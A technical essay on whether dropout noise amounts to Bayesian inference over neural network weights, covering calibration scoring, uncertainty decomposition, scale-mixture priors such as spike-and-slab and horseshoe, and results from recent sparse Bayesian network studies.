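# Dropout noise as Bayesian inference over neural network weights, and whether it gives calibrated robustness

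## Background: dropout, Bayesian neural networks, calibration and robustness

Dropout trains a neural network by switching off a random selection of its units at every training step. A unit is one neuron of a layer, or one filter in the convolutional layers common in image recognition. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, which happens when a large network fits chance patterns in its training set that new data do not share. On MNIST, a benchmark with 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the best published plain feedforward network made 160 errors. Switching off half the hidden units at random, with a cap on the size of each unit's incoming weights, cut that to about 130. Also removing a fifth of the input pixels cut it to about 110.

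During training, then, every pass runs through a different random network. A Bayesian neural network is also random, since it describes uncertainty about its parameters as a probability distribution over them. Because of this resemblance, some researchers treat dropout as a form of Bayesian inference that takes little computation, and use it to estimate how far to trust a prediction. Valdenegro-Toro's (2026) lecture notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still cover dropout for this purpose, alongside ensembles and variational Bayesian networks. Other researchers think the resemblance is superficial.

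### One forward pass

Let the row vector $h$ hold the outputs of the $n$ units in one layer, and let $W$ be the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, so that row $j$ of $W$ holds the outgoing weights of unit $j$. An ordinary network computes $f(hW)$, where $f$ is a nonlinear activation function. Dropout first draws a mask $\xi_j$ for each unit. The mask is a Bernoulli random variable: it equals 0 with probability $p$, the drop rate, and 1 with probability $1-p$, the keep probability. The layer then computes

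$$f(h\,\Xi\,W), \qquad \Xi = \mathrm{diag}(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n).$$

Suppose three units have outputs 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6, and their weights to a unit in the next layer are 0.5, −0.2 and 1.0. Without dropout, that unit receives 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.6. If the dropout masks are 1, 0 and 1, the second unit is dropped and the next-layer unit receives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Training draws new masks for every example and updates only the weights of the subnetwork that remains, so a network with $n$ maskable units amounts to $2^n$ thinned networks that share one set of weights.

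Matrix multiplication is associative, so $(h\,\Xi)W = h(\Xi W)$. The left side masks units, and the right side multiplies row $j$ of the weight matrix by $\xi_j$. Zeroing a unit therefore gives the same output as zeroing its row of outgoing weights, for every input and any activation function. (In papers that write the weights on the left, the rows become columns.) *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth, 2019) bases its whole argument on this step, which turns noise on units into randomness in the weights without approximation.

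Masking also multiplies the expected input to the next layer by $1-p$, so the weights or outputs must be rescaled to compensate. Hinton and colleagues used a drop rate of 0.5 and halved the outgoing weights at test time. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) multiplies them by the keep probability, which it calls $p$, the reverse of the usage here. The PyTorch library instead divides the surviving outputs by $1-p$ during training, so evaluation needs no correction. With this scaling, the masks 1, 0, 1 in the example above, where $p = 0.5$, yield 1.6, and the average over all eight possible combinations of masks is again 0.6.

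The usual test-time network has no masks. It reproduces the average input to each unit of the next layer, but not the average output of the thinned networks, because $f$ is nonlinear. Hinton and colleagues note that for a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output (the function that turns final scores, or logits, into probabilities), it gives exactly the geometric mean of the $2^n$ predictions. In deeper networks it is an approximation. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout leaves the masks on at test time and averages the predictions of several random passes.

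Linear regression is a case where the noise can be averaged away exactly. Put rescaled masks on the input features $x_{ij}$, where $i$ indexes examples and $j$ features, and the expected squared error becomes

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j x_{ij}w_j\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2 .$$

The second term is a penalty on squared weights, known as L2 regularisation or weight decay, with a separate coefficient for each feature. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) also describes this equivalence, which does not involve a probability distribution over weights.

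### A distribution over the weights

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights $W$. A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over settings. The prior $p(W)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data; independent Gaussians centred on zero are a common choice. The likelihood $p(D \mid W)$ is the probability that a network with weights $W$ gives to the labels in the training set $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, and a prediction for a new input $x^*$ averages over networks according to their posterior probability:

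$$p(W \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, W)\,p(W \mid D)\,dW .$$

Hinton and colleagues mentioned Bayesian model averaging in 2012 mainly to contrast it with dropout. Bayesian averaging weights each model by its posterior probability, while dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives all thinned networks equal importance and relies on training to adapt the weights they share.

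Sommer and Rügamer (2026) explain in *Position* that the exact posterior is hard to compute because of its denominator, $p(D)$. Computing $p(D)$ requires integrating $p(D \mid W)\,p(W)$ over every possible setting of the weights. The likelihood is a complicated nonlinear function of $W$, so the integral has no closed form. Brute force is infeasible because trying ten values for each of a million weights would take $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations.

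The option that takes the least computation is the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate, the single weight setting with the highest posterior density. Finding it does not require $p(D)$, which is the same for all $W$. With a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$, the log prior is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so MAP training is ordinary training with weight decay. However, the MAP estimate discards the spread of the posterior, which was the reason for computing the posterior.

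Variational inference tries to keep some of it. One picks a tractable family of distributions, the variational posterior $q(W)$, and looks for the member closest to the true posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q - \log r]$, which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The derivation is short. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

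$$\log p(D) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(D \mid W)\,p(W)}{q(W)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D \mid W)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Substituting Bayes' rule shows that the gap between the two sides is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q(W)\,\|\,p(W \mid D))$. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $q$, raising the bound must shrink that gap. This is useful because, as *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) points out, neither the evidence nor the divergence from the posterior can be computed by itself, but computing the bound requires neither.

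The KL term in the bound is the divergence from $q$ to the prior, and it penalizes $q$ for differing from the prior. Without it, the best $q$ would put all its probability on the weights that fit the training data best. The likelihood term is a sum over training examples, while the KL term enters only once, so as the number of examples grows, the data outweigh the prior and $q$ narrows if the family allows it. Statisticians call this narrowing posterior contraction.

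The derivation does not require $q$ to be a distribution over weights. Guenter and Sideris (2022), in *Robust Learning of Parsimonious Deep Neural Networks*, define $q$ over the masks and compute only a MAP estimate of the weights. Two papers can therefore both use "variational" to refer to uncertainty about different things.

A simpler alternative is the deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Sommer and Rügamer call it a strong baseline for predictive uncertainty, but say it validly approximates the posterior only in special cases. They favour sampling from the posterior directly, and argue that for networks with millions of parameters this now takes about as much computation as the initial training.

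### Calibration and how to score it

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$, predictions made with confidence $c$ are correct with probability $c$. For example, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*).

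Write $r_{nk}$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $k$ on example $n$, $y_n$ for the true class, $N$ for the number of examples and $K$ for the number of classes. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log r_{n y_n}, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_n\sum_k \big(r_{nk} - \mathbf{1}[y_n = k]\big)^2 .$$

Some papers leave out the division by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. NLL grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true class goes to zero, so confident errors raise it heavily.

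Expected calibration error (ECE) measures something narrower. It sorts predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Take 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
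| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.30 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.14. Overall confidence (0.66) exceeds overall accuracy (0.58) by only 0.08, because the middle bin is underconfident and partly offsets the overconfidence in the other two. The ECE uses absolute values, so gaps in different bins can't cancel, but overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin still can.

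A forecaster can achieve a low ECE without making useful predictions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that returning the overall class frequencies for every input gives perfect calibration. Suppose 70 per cent of cases belong to class A and the rest to class B. Forecasting A with probability 0.7 every time puts all predictions in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7. The ECE is zero, but the forecast does not distinguish one case from another. A classifier that always gives 0.95 to the correct class has a worse ECE, 0.05, but a better NLL (0.05 against 0.61) and a better Brier score (0.0025 against 0.21). ECE alone ranks the less useful forecast higher, which is a reason to be wary of comparisons that report only ECE.

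Temperature scaling corrects poor calibration with little computation and no Bayesian inference. It divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, choosing $T$ to minimise NLL on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53 per cent to 1.26 per cent. Any claim about dropout's probabilities has to be compared with this baseline. However, $T$ is fitted to data resembling the training set and stays the same for every later input, however different that input is.

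### Uncertainty that data can remove

A model may predict 50:50 because the labels are noisy, like the toss of a fair coin, or because there is too little data to determine which of several networks is right. Uncertainty from noise in the data is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that more data would remove is called epistemic. The distinction depends on how the problem is set up, because, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce the supposedly irreducible aleatoric part.

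The standard formula splits the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction:

$$H\big[\mathbb{E}_q\, p(y \mid x, W)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\, H\big[p(y \mid x, W)\big] + I(y; W).$$

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part. The second, the mutual information between label and weights, is the epistemic part and measures how much the sampled networks' predictions differ. If two equally probable networks both predict 50:50 between classes A and B, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives A probability 1 and the other gives B probability 1, the average is still 50:50, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. A single network's softmax output cannot distinguish these cases, and Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warn that softmax probability can be high even when uncertainty about the model is great.

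However, the formula and the definition do not always agree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, 0 and 1. Every training input is 0, and its labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 is a hidden bit, and the coin flips carry no information about it. Under the formula, the uncertainty at input 1 is entirely epistemic, yet more training data never reduces it, while observing one label at input 1 removes it. So the "more data" in the definition has to include data from outside the training distribution, which matters most for unfamiliar inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) adds that, for finite data, the mutual information can be a very poor estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove. I would also not rely on a high "epistemic" score to flag unfamiliar inputs,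 because *Position* (2026), a position paper on uncertainty representation, cites experiments in which the aleatoric measure detected them better.

### Three meanings of "robust"

Robustness to distribution shift concerns how a network behaves on deployment data that differ from its training data. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Other shifts change how common each class is, or introduce objects from outside the training classes, which the network cannot label correctly. Corruption benchmarks make covariate shift measurable. CIFAR-10-C applies artificial damage such as blur and noise to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of corruption at five intensities each.

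Adversarial robustness is robustness to input changes that an attacker chooses. The attacker searches for the change that most damages the prediction while staying within a small distance of the original input, often too small for a person to notice. A model that performs well on average under random corruptions may still fail on these worst-case changes.

Guenter and Sideris call their training method, which removes unneeded units, robust because it reaches consistent network sizes and accuracy whatever the initial weights and the size of the starting network. This sense of robustness doesn't concern test inputs, so a method could have it and still produce networks that fail on blurred photographs.

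Calibrated robustness means that a model's confidence falls to match its accuracy when inputs change. Suppose a network is right on 95 per cent of clean images and 60 per cent of badly blurred ones. If its average confidence also drops from about 95 to about 60 per cent, it has calibrated robustness, at least on average. If its confidence stays at 90 per cent, it does not. Ovadia and colleagues describe the same ideal, in which uncertainty rises as accuracy declines, so that users can tell when to stop relying on the model. Testing for it requires measuring calibration at each level of shift, along with a proper scoring rule, because a model can be calibrated but uninformative. Calibrated robustness is harder to achieve against an attacker, who can search for inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

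### Four positions on the noise

Nalisnick and colleagues interpret dropout noise as a prior, because a Gaussian weight multiplied by a random mask follows a Gaussian scale mixture, a standard prior in Bayesian statistics. Gal and Ghahramani interpret it as an approximate posterior, so applying a random set of masks samples one plausible network. Guenter and Sideris use the masks to select units, with a learned keep probability for each unit that training drives towards 0 or 1. Researchers who see dropout as a regulariser without a Bayesian meaning can cite linear regression, where the noise amounts to a penalty on large weights.

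## The view that the noise is a prior on the weights

Masking a unit has the same effect as masking its row of outgoing weights. Nalisnick and colleagues also assume that each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and conclude that dropout noise belongs to the prior. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (Nalisnick, Anandkumar and Smyth, 2015) made this argument for fully connected networks. *Unifying the Dropout Family Through Structured Shrinkage Priors* (Nalisnick and Smyth, 2018), an early version of the 2019 paper, extended it to other architectures.

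### From a random scale to dropout

Let $z$ be a Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$, and let $\xi$ be an independent random scale. If $\xi$ had a fixed value $c$, the product $cz$ would be Gaussian with variance $c^2\sigma_0^2$, because multiplying a Gaussian by a constant gives another Gaussian. Since $\xi$ is random, the density of $w = \xi z$ is an average over its possible values:

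$$p(w) = \int \mathcal{N}(w;\, 0,\, \sigma_0^2\xi^2)\; p(\xi)\, d\xi .$$

This is a Gaussian scale mixture, a blend of Gaussians that share a centre but differ in width.

A network layer with such a prior has two equivalent forms. The hierarchical form keeps the scale inside the prior, and the expanded form moves it into the forward pass:

$$\text{hierarchical:}\quad V_{jk} \mid \xi_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_0^2\xi_j^2), \quad \text{layer output } f(hV);$$

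$$\text{expanded:}\quad W_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_0^2), \quad \text{layer output } f(h\,\Xi\,W).$$

The matrices $V$ and $\Xi W$ have the same joint distribution, so both forms define the same distribution over the network's outputs. The expanded form is the dropout forward pass. The equivalence is exact for a network of any depth.

For dropout, $\xi$ is 1 with prior keep probability $\pi = 1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The integral becomes a sum of two terms:

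$$p(w) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(w;0,\sigma_0^2) + (1-\pi)\,\delta_0(w),$$

where $\delta_0$ is a point mass at zero. This is the spike-and-slab prior, which statisticians use to decide which variables belong in a regression. Dividing the surviving outputs by $\pi$, as PyTorch does, only makes the slab wider.

Lynn Kuo and Bani Mallick used the expanded form for linear regression in 1998. Their model is $y_i = \sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j x_{ij} + \epsilon_i$, where each indicator $\gamma_j$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which amounts to dropout on the input features at a rate of 0.5. Kuo and Mallick wanted the posterior probability that $\gamma_j = 1$, which is the probability, given the data, that feature $j$ belongs in the model. Ordinary dropout does not estimate this probability. O’Hara and Sillanpää (2009) explain in *A Review of Bayesian Variable Selection Methods* that it can be estimated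 by sampling indicators and effects from their joint posterior and counting how often each indicator equals 1.

O'Hara and Sillanpää also note that the sampler works poorly when the slab is very wide. While an indicator is 0, the data don't constrain the effect $\beta_j$, so the sampler draws it from its prior. A draw from a slab that wide rarely lands near a value that the data support, so the indicator seldom switches back to 1. Dropout without weight decay corresponds to an infinitely wide slab. Such a slab has no finite total probability to compare with the spike, so posterior inclusion probabilities are not well defined.

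Other noise distributions give other well-known priors, as Nalisnick and Smyth list:

| Noise on the unit, $\xi$ | Distribution of $\xi^2$ | Prior on each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli | Bernoulli | Spike-and-slab |
| Gaussian | Chi-squared | Generalised hyperbolic |
| Rayleigh | Exponential | Laplace |
| Inverse Nakagami | Inverse gamma | Student-t |
| Half-Cauchy | No standard name | Horseshoe |

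The Laplace row, for example, follows because the square of a Rayleigh variable is exponential, and a Gaussian with an exponentially distributed variance has a Laplace distribution. The Gaussian row holds for noise centred on zero, but Gaussian dropout in practice uses noise centred on 1, whose square has a noncentral chi-squared distribution.

These priors differ in how hard they pull weights towards zero. Take a regression with uncorrelated features, scaled so that the data and a scale of $\xi = 1$ carry equal weight. Given the scale, the posterior mean of a coefficient is $(1-\kappa)$ times its least-squares estimate, with $\kappa = 1/(1+\xi^2)$. A Bernoulli mask allows only $\kappa = 1$, which removes the coefficient, or $\kappa = 0.5$, which halves it. With half-Cauchy noise, $\kappa$ can take any value between 0 and 1, but its density is highest at the two ends: it is below 0.1 with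 probability 0.20 and above 0.9 with the same probability. The U shape of this density gives the horseshoe prior its name. The prior shrinks many coefficients almost to zero and leaves a few nearly untouched. (The log-uniform prior behind variational Gaussian dropout has a similar peak at zero and heavy tails, but does not exactly match any row of the table.)

### One scale for a row, or for a layer

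Dropout draws one mask value per unit, so all of that unit's outgoing weights share a scale. David MacKay and Radford Neal proposed priors with this structure in the 1990s under the name automatic relevance determination. If the shared scale is close to zero, the weights are too, and the unit has almost no influence on the next layer. The prior therefore selects units, or input features in the first layer.

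With a keep probability of $\pi = 0.8$ and a slab variance of 1, each weight is exactly zero with probability 0.2 and has variance $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. Its fourth moment is $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, so its kurtosis is $2.4/0.8^2 = 3.75$. Any Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, so the tails here are only slightly heavier.

Two weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ in the same row are uncorrelated because the underlying Gaussians are independent, but their sizes are related. With a shared mask, $\mathbb{E}[w_1^2w_2^2] = 0.8$, so the covariance of the squares is $0.8 - 0.8^2 = 0.16$. Each square has variance $2.4 - 0.64 = 1.76$, so the correlation between the squares is $0.16/1.76 \approx 0.09$. With independent masks, $\mathbb{E}[w_1^2w_2^2]$ would be $0.8^2$ and the squares would be uncorrelated.

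The small correlation of 0.09 understates the effect on a whole row. In a row of 100 weights, a shared mask sets all of them to zero with probability 0.2, while independent masks would do so with probability $0.2^{100}$, or about $10^{-70}$.

DropConnect (2013) masks each weight independently. Each weight has the same spike-and-slab prior as under dropout, but the prior does not select units. Nalisnick and Smyth suggest that this may be why DropConnect never became as popular as dropout. They offer no experiment for this, and a simpler explanation is that DropConnect needs a random number for every weight instead of one for every unit.

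Researchers also differ in which weights they tie together. In *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026), a horseshoe prior multiplies all of a unit's incoming weights by the same scale. Shrinking these weights to zero, including the bias, fixes the unit's output at $f(0)$, where $f$ is the activation function. This removes the unit if $f(0) = 0$, as with ReLU and tanh, but a sigmoid unit would still output 0.5. In convolutional networks, using one scale per filter reproduces SpatialDropout, which drops entire filter outputs.

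A group can also be a whole layer. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to its own input. Nalisnick and colleagues give each layer a scale $\tau_l$:

$$h_l = f(\tau_l\, h_{l-1} W_l) + h_{l-1}.$$

When $\tau_l = 0$ and $f(0) = 0$, the layer passes its input on unchanged, so the prior can remove the layer without disconnecting the network. This is called automatic depth determination. Combining the two priors gives each weight the variance $\sigma_0^2\tau_l^2\xi_{lj}^2$, which allows the network to lose whole layers as well as single units in the remaining layers.

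The depth prior also accounts for stochastic depth, a training method that skips residual layers at random. Stochastic depth puts the mask outside the activation function, but this makes no difference for ReLU, because $f(\tau a) = \tau f(a)$ for any $\tau \ge 0$. A point in favour of the prior view is that it explains several separately invented noise methods and gives a rule for designing others, in which weights that should disappear together share the same random scale.

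### Dropout training as a bound on the posterior density

A prior alone does not explain what training does with it. In the expanded form, averaging over the masks gives the posterior density of the weights $W$. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(W \mid D) = \log \mathbb{E}_{p(\xi)}\big[p(D \mid W,\Xi)\big] - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

The weights that maximise this expression are the marginal MAP estimate, so called because the masks have been averaged (marginalised) out. By Jensen's inequality, moving the logarithm inside the expectation can only lower the value:

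$$\log p(W \mid D) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\xi)}\big[\log p(D \mid W,\Xi)\big] - \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \text{const}.$$

The right-hand side is the objective of dropout training with weight decay, and each training step estimates it using sampled masks. Letting $\sigma_0^2$ go to infinity removes the weight decay and leaves plain dropout. So dropout training maximises a lower bound on the log posterior density of the weights.

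The bound can be loose. Suppose that there are ten training examples and only two possible masks, A and B, with equal probability. For some fixed $W$, the network gives each correct label probability 0.9 under mask A and 0.5 under mask B. The dropout objective averages the two log-likelihoods, which gives −3.99. The exact log of the average likelihood is

$$\log\tfrac12\big(0.9^{10} + 0.5^{10}\big) = -1.74 .$$

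This calculation applies one mask to all ten examples, as a prior over weights requires. In practice, dropout draws a new mask for every example. Under a model that did the same, the exact value would be $10\log 0.7 = -3.57$. The dropout objective is −3.99 in both cases, because the expectation of a sum does not depend on whether its terms share a mask. The objective is therefore a valid bound for both the model with uncertain weights and the model with fresh noise on every example, so the training procedure is consistent with the prior view but does not establish it.

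The expanded and hierarchical forms describe the same model, but only the expanded form gives a bound that is usable as a training objective for Bernoulli and Rayleigh noise. In the hierarchical form, the masks appear in the log prior of the weights, and a zero mask gives every nonzero weight a log density of minus infinity. The average over Bernoulli masks is then also minus infinity, so there is nothing to maximise. Nalisnick and Smyth analyse this more generally for noise that shrinks weights strongly. The leading term of the gap in Jensen's inequality is proportional to the variance of $\xi$ in the expanded form and to the variance of $1/\xi^2$ in the hierarchical form. The variance of $1/\xi^2$ is infinite for Bernoulli and Rayleigh noise.

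Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) tried two ways to improve on the standard bound. The importance-weighted objective draws several masks and averages their likelihoods before taking the logarithm. In the example above, where each draw applies one mask to all ten examples, two draws raise the expected bound from −3.99 to −2.87, and more draws bring it closer to −1.74. In each training update, this objective gives the most weight to the masks under which the network fits the data best, so a single mask can dominate. The tail-adaptive objective limits this by weighting masks by the rank of their likelihoods.

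Nalisnick and colleagues report that both strategies improved on the standard dropout approximation in regression benchmarks. But a tighter bound does not guarantee better predictions, because it only brings training closer to the marginal MAP estimate, which may not give the best predictions.

### Which weights survive the noise

The 2015 paper asked what kind of weights this prior favours. Nalisnick and colleagues worked in the hierarchical form and estimated each unit's scale from the data. Apart from a term that depends only on the noise distribution, the squared scale comes out as the average, over the $d$ weights in the row, of each weight's squared posterior mean plus its posterior variance. Putting this back into the Gaussian prior, with each weight near its posterior mean, gives a penalty for row $j$ of roughly

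$$\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\;\frac{d}{1 + \sum_k \mathrm{Var}[v_{jk}] \big/ \sum_k v_{jk}^2}.$$

The penalty becomes small if the weights go to zero or if their posterior variance becomes large compared with their squared size. A large posterior variance means that the network tolerates changes in the weight. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that multiplicative noise makes weights either sparse or insensitive to rescaling. This fits dropout, which repeatedly multiplies each unit's output by 0 or 1 during training. But the derivation requires continuous noise, so it does not strictly cover dropout.

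The result suggests pruning the weights with the lowest sum of absolute posterior mean and posterior standard deviation, $|\mu| + \sigma$, as Nalisnick and colleagues did. A common rule instead removes those with the lowest ratio, $|\mu|/\sigma$. The two rules can remove weights in opposite orders. For example, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has a sum of 1.5 and a ratio of 0.5, while one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05 has a sum of 0.15 and a ratio of 2, so only the common rule removes the first weight before the second.

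They trained networks with dropout on MNIST digits, film reviews and song data, then turned the noise off and drew 10,000 posterior samples of the weights to estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. On all three, the new rule removed at least 20 per cent more of the weights before test error rose sharply. They also trained networks by estimating the scales directly, but this did not beat ordinary noise training on any deep architecture they tried. They suspected the cause was poor estimates of the posterior moments.

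A large variance is an unreliable sign of quality, because a weight's posterior variance may also be large when the data contain no information about the weight. Its posterior is then the same as its prior. The sum rule keeps such weights, which do no harm on familiar inputs but can on unfamiliar ones.

### Masks that the data never update

The marginal MAP estimate is a single setting of $W$, so dropout training discards all uncertainty about the slab values, and only the masks remain random at test time. MC dropout draws these masks with the same keep probability as in training, which under this view means drawing them from the prior.

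The two-mask example shows how much this can matter. After ten training examples, Bayes' rule gives mask A a posterior probability of

$$\frac{0.9^{10}}{0.9^{10}+0.5^{10}} \approx 0.997 .$$

Suppose the correct label of a new example also has probability 0.9 under A and 0.5 under B. Averaging over the posterior gives that label a probability of about 0.90. Averaging over the prior, as MC dropout does, gives 0.70, and would still give 0.70 after a million examples if $W$ stayed the same. In a real network, training changes $W$ and may make different masks lead to similar predictions. The spread of MC dropout predictions therefore depends on the data, but only through the point estimate.

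To the objection that dropout's uncertainty does not shrink as data accumulates, Nalisnick and Smyth reply that a fixed drop rate is not a defect, because a prior should not depend on the data. This is a fair defence of the prior, but predictions should use the posterior, and dropout supplies only a prior over masks and one setting of the weights. Methods that learn a keep probability for each unit go further, because they let the data change the distribution of the masks.

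Separating the prior from the method of inference lets one keep dropout's prior and compute the posterior another way. Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, using independent spike-and-slab priors on the weights, which is DropConnect's prior. Their sampler moves each weight continuously through its possible values. When a weight reaches zero, it stays there for a random time, and the fraction of time it spends at zero estimates the posterior probability of the spike.

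On the Boston Housing data, with a 752-parameter network and a prior keep probability of 0.3, one version of the sampler set 67 per cent of the weights to zero. Its root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 2.97, against 2.86 for a standard sampler with a Gaussian prior, a small difference compared with the variation between data splits. Its 90 per cent prediction intervals contained 92 per cent of the test values. With a keep probability of 0.1, the share of zeros rose to 86 per cent and the RMSE to 3.07. These shares are close to the 70 and 90 per cent expected under the prior, so the prior still largely determined how many weights were set to zero.

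Allowing weights to be exactly zero helped where the data carry no information about them. In MNIST, this is true of the weights attached to some pixels near the edge, which are black in every training image. All these weights kept random nonzero values under a Gaussian prior, but only 5 per cent were nonzero in the posterior draws under the spike-and-slab prior. When Arnstad and colleagues added random noise to the test images, the sparse fully connected network was clearly more robust than the dense Bayesian one, though less robust than an ordinarily trained network. In a convolutional network, whose filters are shared across pixel positions, the two Bayesian versions performed similarly. Each result comes from a single run that the researchers did not expect to have converged. They leave priors that switch off whole units, as dropout's does, to future work.

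Theory also supports such priors, provided that one uses the full posterior. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a sparse network narrows around the true function at close to the best possible rate. This holds for spike-and-slab priors and some continuous shrinkage priors, but the horseshoe does not directly meet the conditions. These results do not apply to a single weight setting with masks drawn from the prior.

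### Horseshoe and Dirichlet priors

Statisticians continue to develop scale-mixture priors for neural networks, mostly without using dropout to fit them. *Shrinkage prior for implicit generative models* (2026), for instance, puts horseshoe priors on the parameters of generative networks. Continuous priors like these are easier to sample from than a spike-and-slab prior because they have no point mass. But they never set a weight exactly to zero, so pruning requires choosing a threshold.

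Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, change how the weights in a group share their variance. They group the incoming weights of each unit and give weight $k$ of unit $j$ the prior

$$w_{jk} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \tau^2\lambda_j^2\phi_{jk}), \qquad \sum_k \phi_{jk} = 1,$$

where $\tau$ is a scale for the layer, $\lambda_j$ is a scale for the unit, and the shares $\phi_{jk}$ follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over proportions. Each unit thus has a variance budget to divide among its incoming weights. When the shares are nearly equal, the prior reduces to an ordinary unit-level scale mixture, such as a horseshoe with one scale per unit. When the shares are very uneven, a few weights take most of the budget.

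This allows a kind of dependence that dropout's prior does not. A shared mask can only make the variances of two weights rise and fall together. Under the Dirichlet prior, the covariance between two variances in a group of $m$ weights has the same sign as

$$a\,m\,\mathrm{Var}[\lambda_j^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda_j^2]\big)^2,$$

where $a$ is the Dirichlet concentration parameter, and small values of $a$ make the shares uneven. If the unit's scale varies a great deal, the weights grow and shrink together, as under dropout. If it varies little, they compete, and one weight's gain is another's loss.

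Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik tested two versions, one with half-Cauchy unit scales (the Dirichlet horseshoe) and one with lighter-tailed Student-t scales. Their network had one hidden layer of 16 units, which was small enough for them to sample the posterior with the No-U-Turn Sampler, a standard method that is accurate but slow. They compared both versions with a Gaussian prior and with a regularised horseshoe, which limits how large a weight can become. The table gives results for the Friedman problem, a simulated regression in which only five of ten inputs matter, and for breast-cancer diagnosis with 114 test cases.

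| Prior | Friedman RMSE, 100 examples | Friedman RMSE, 500 examples | Cancer NLL | Cancer ECE | Safe under attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.601 | 1.150 | 0.129 | 0.027 | 58% | 15% |
| Regularised horseshoe | 2.079 | 1.113 | 0.101 | 0.032 | 58% | 2% |
| Dirichlet horseshoe | 2.359 | 1.106 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 63% | 3% |
| Dirichlet Student-t | 1.887 | 1.107 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 76% | 3% |

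The prior mattered most when data were scarce. With 100 examples, the Dirichlet Student-t prior reduced the error by more than a quarter relative to the Gaussian, but with 500 examples all four priors gave similar errors. The pattern was the same on Abalone, a data set of shellfish measurements with strongly correlated inputs. When the model was trained on a tenth of the data, the RMSE was 2.48 under the Dirichlet horseshoe and 2.92 under the Gaussian. With the full training set, it was 1.97 and 1.99. The Dirichlet priors' advantage was clearer in pruning. On Abalone, removing up to about 90 per cent of the weights from each posterior sample barely changed the error under the Dirichlet horseshoe, while under the Gaussian and the regularised horseshoe the error began to rise at 40 to 50 per cent.

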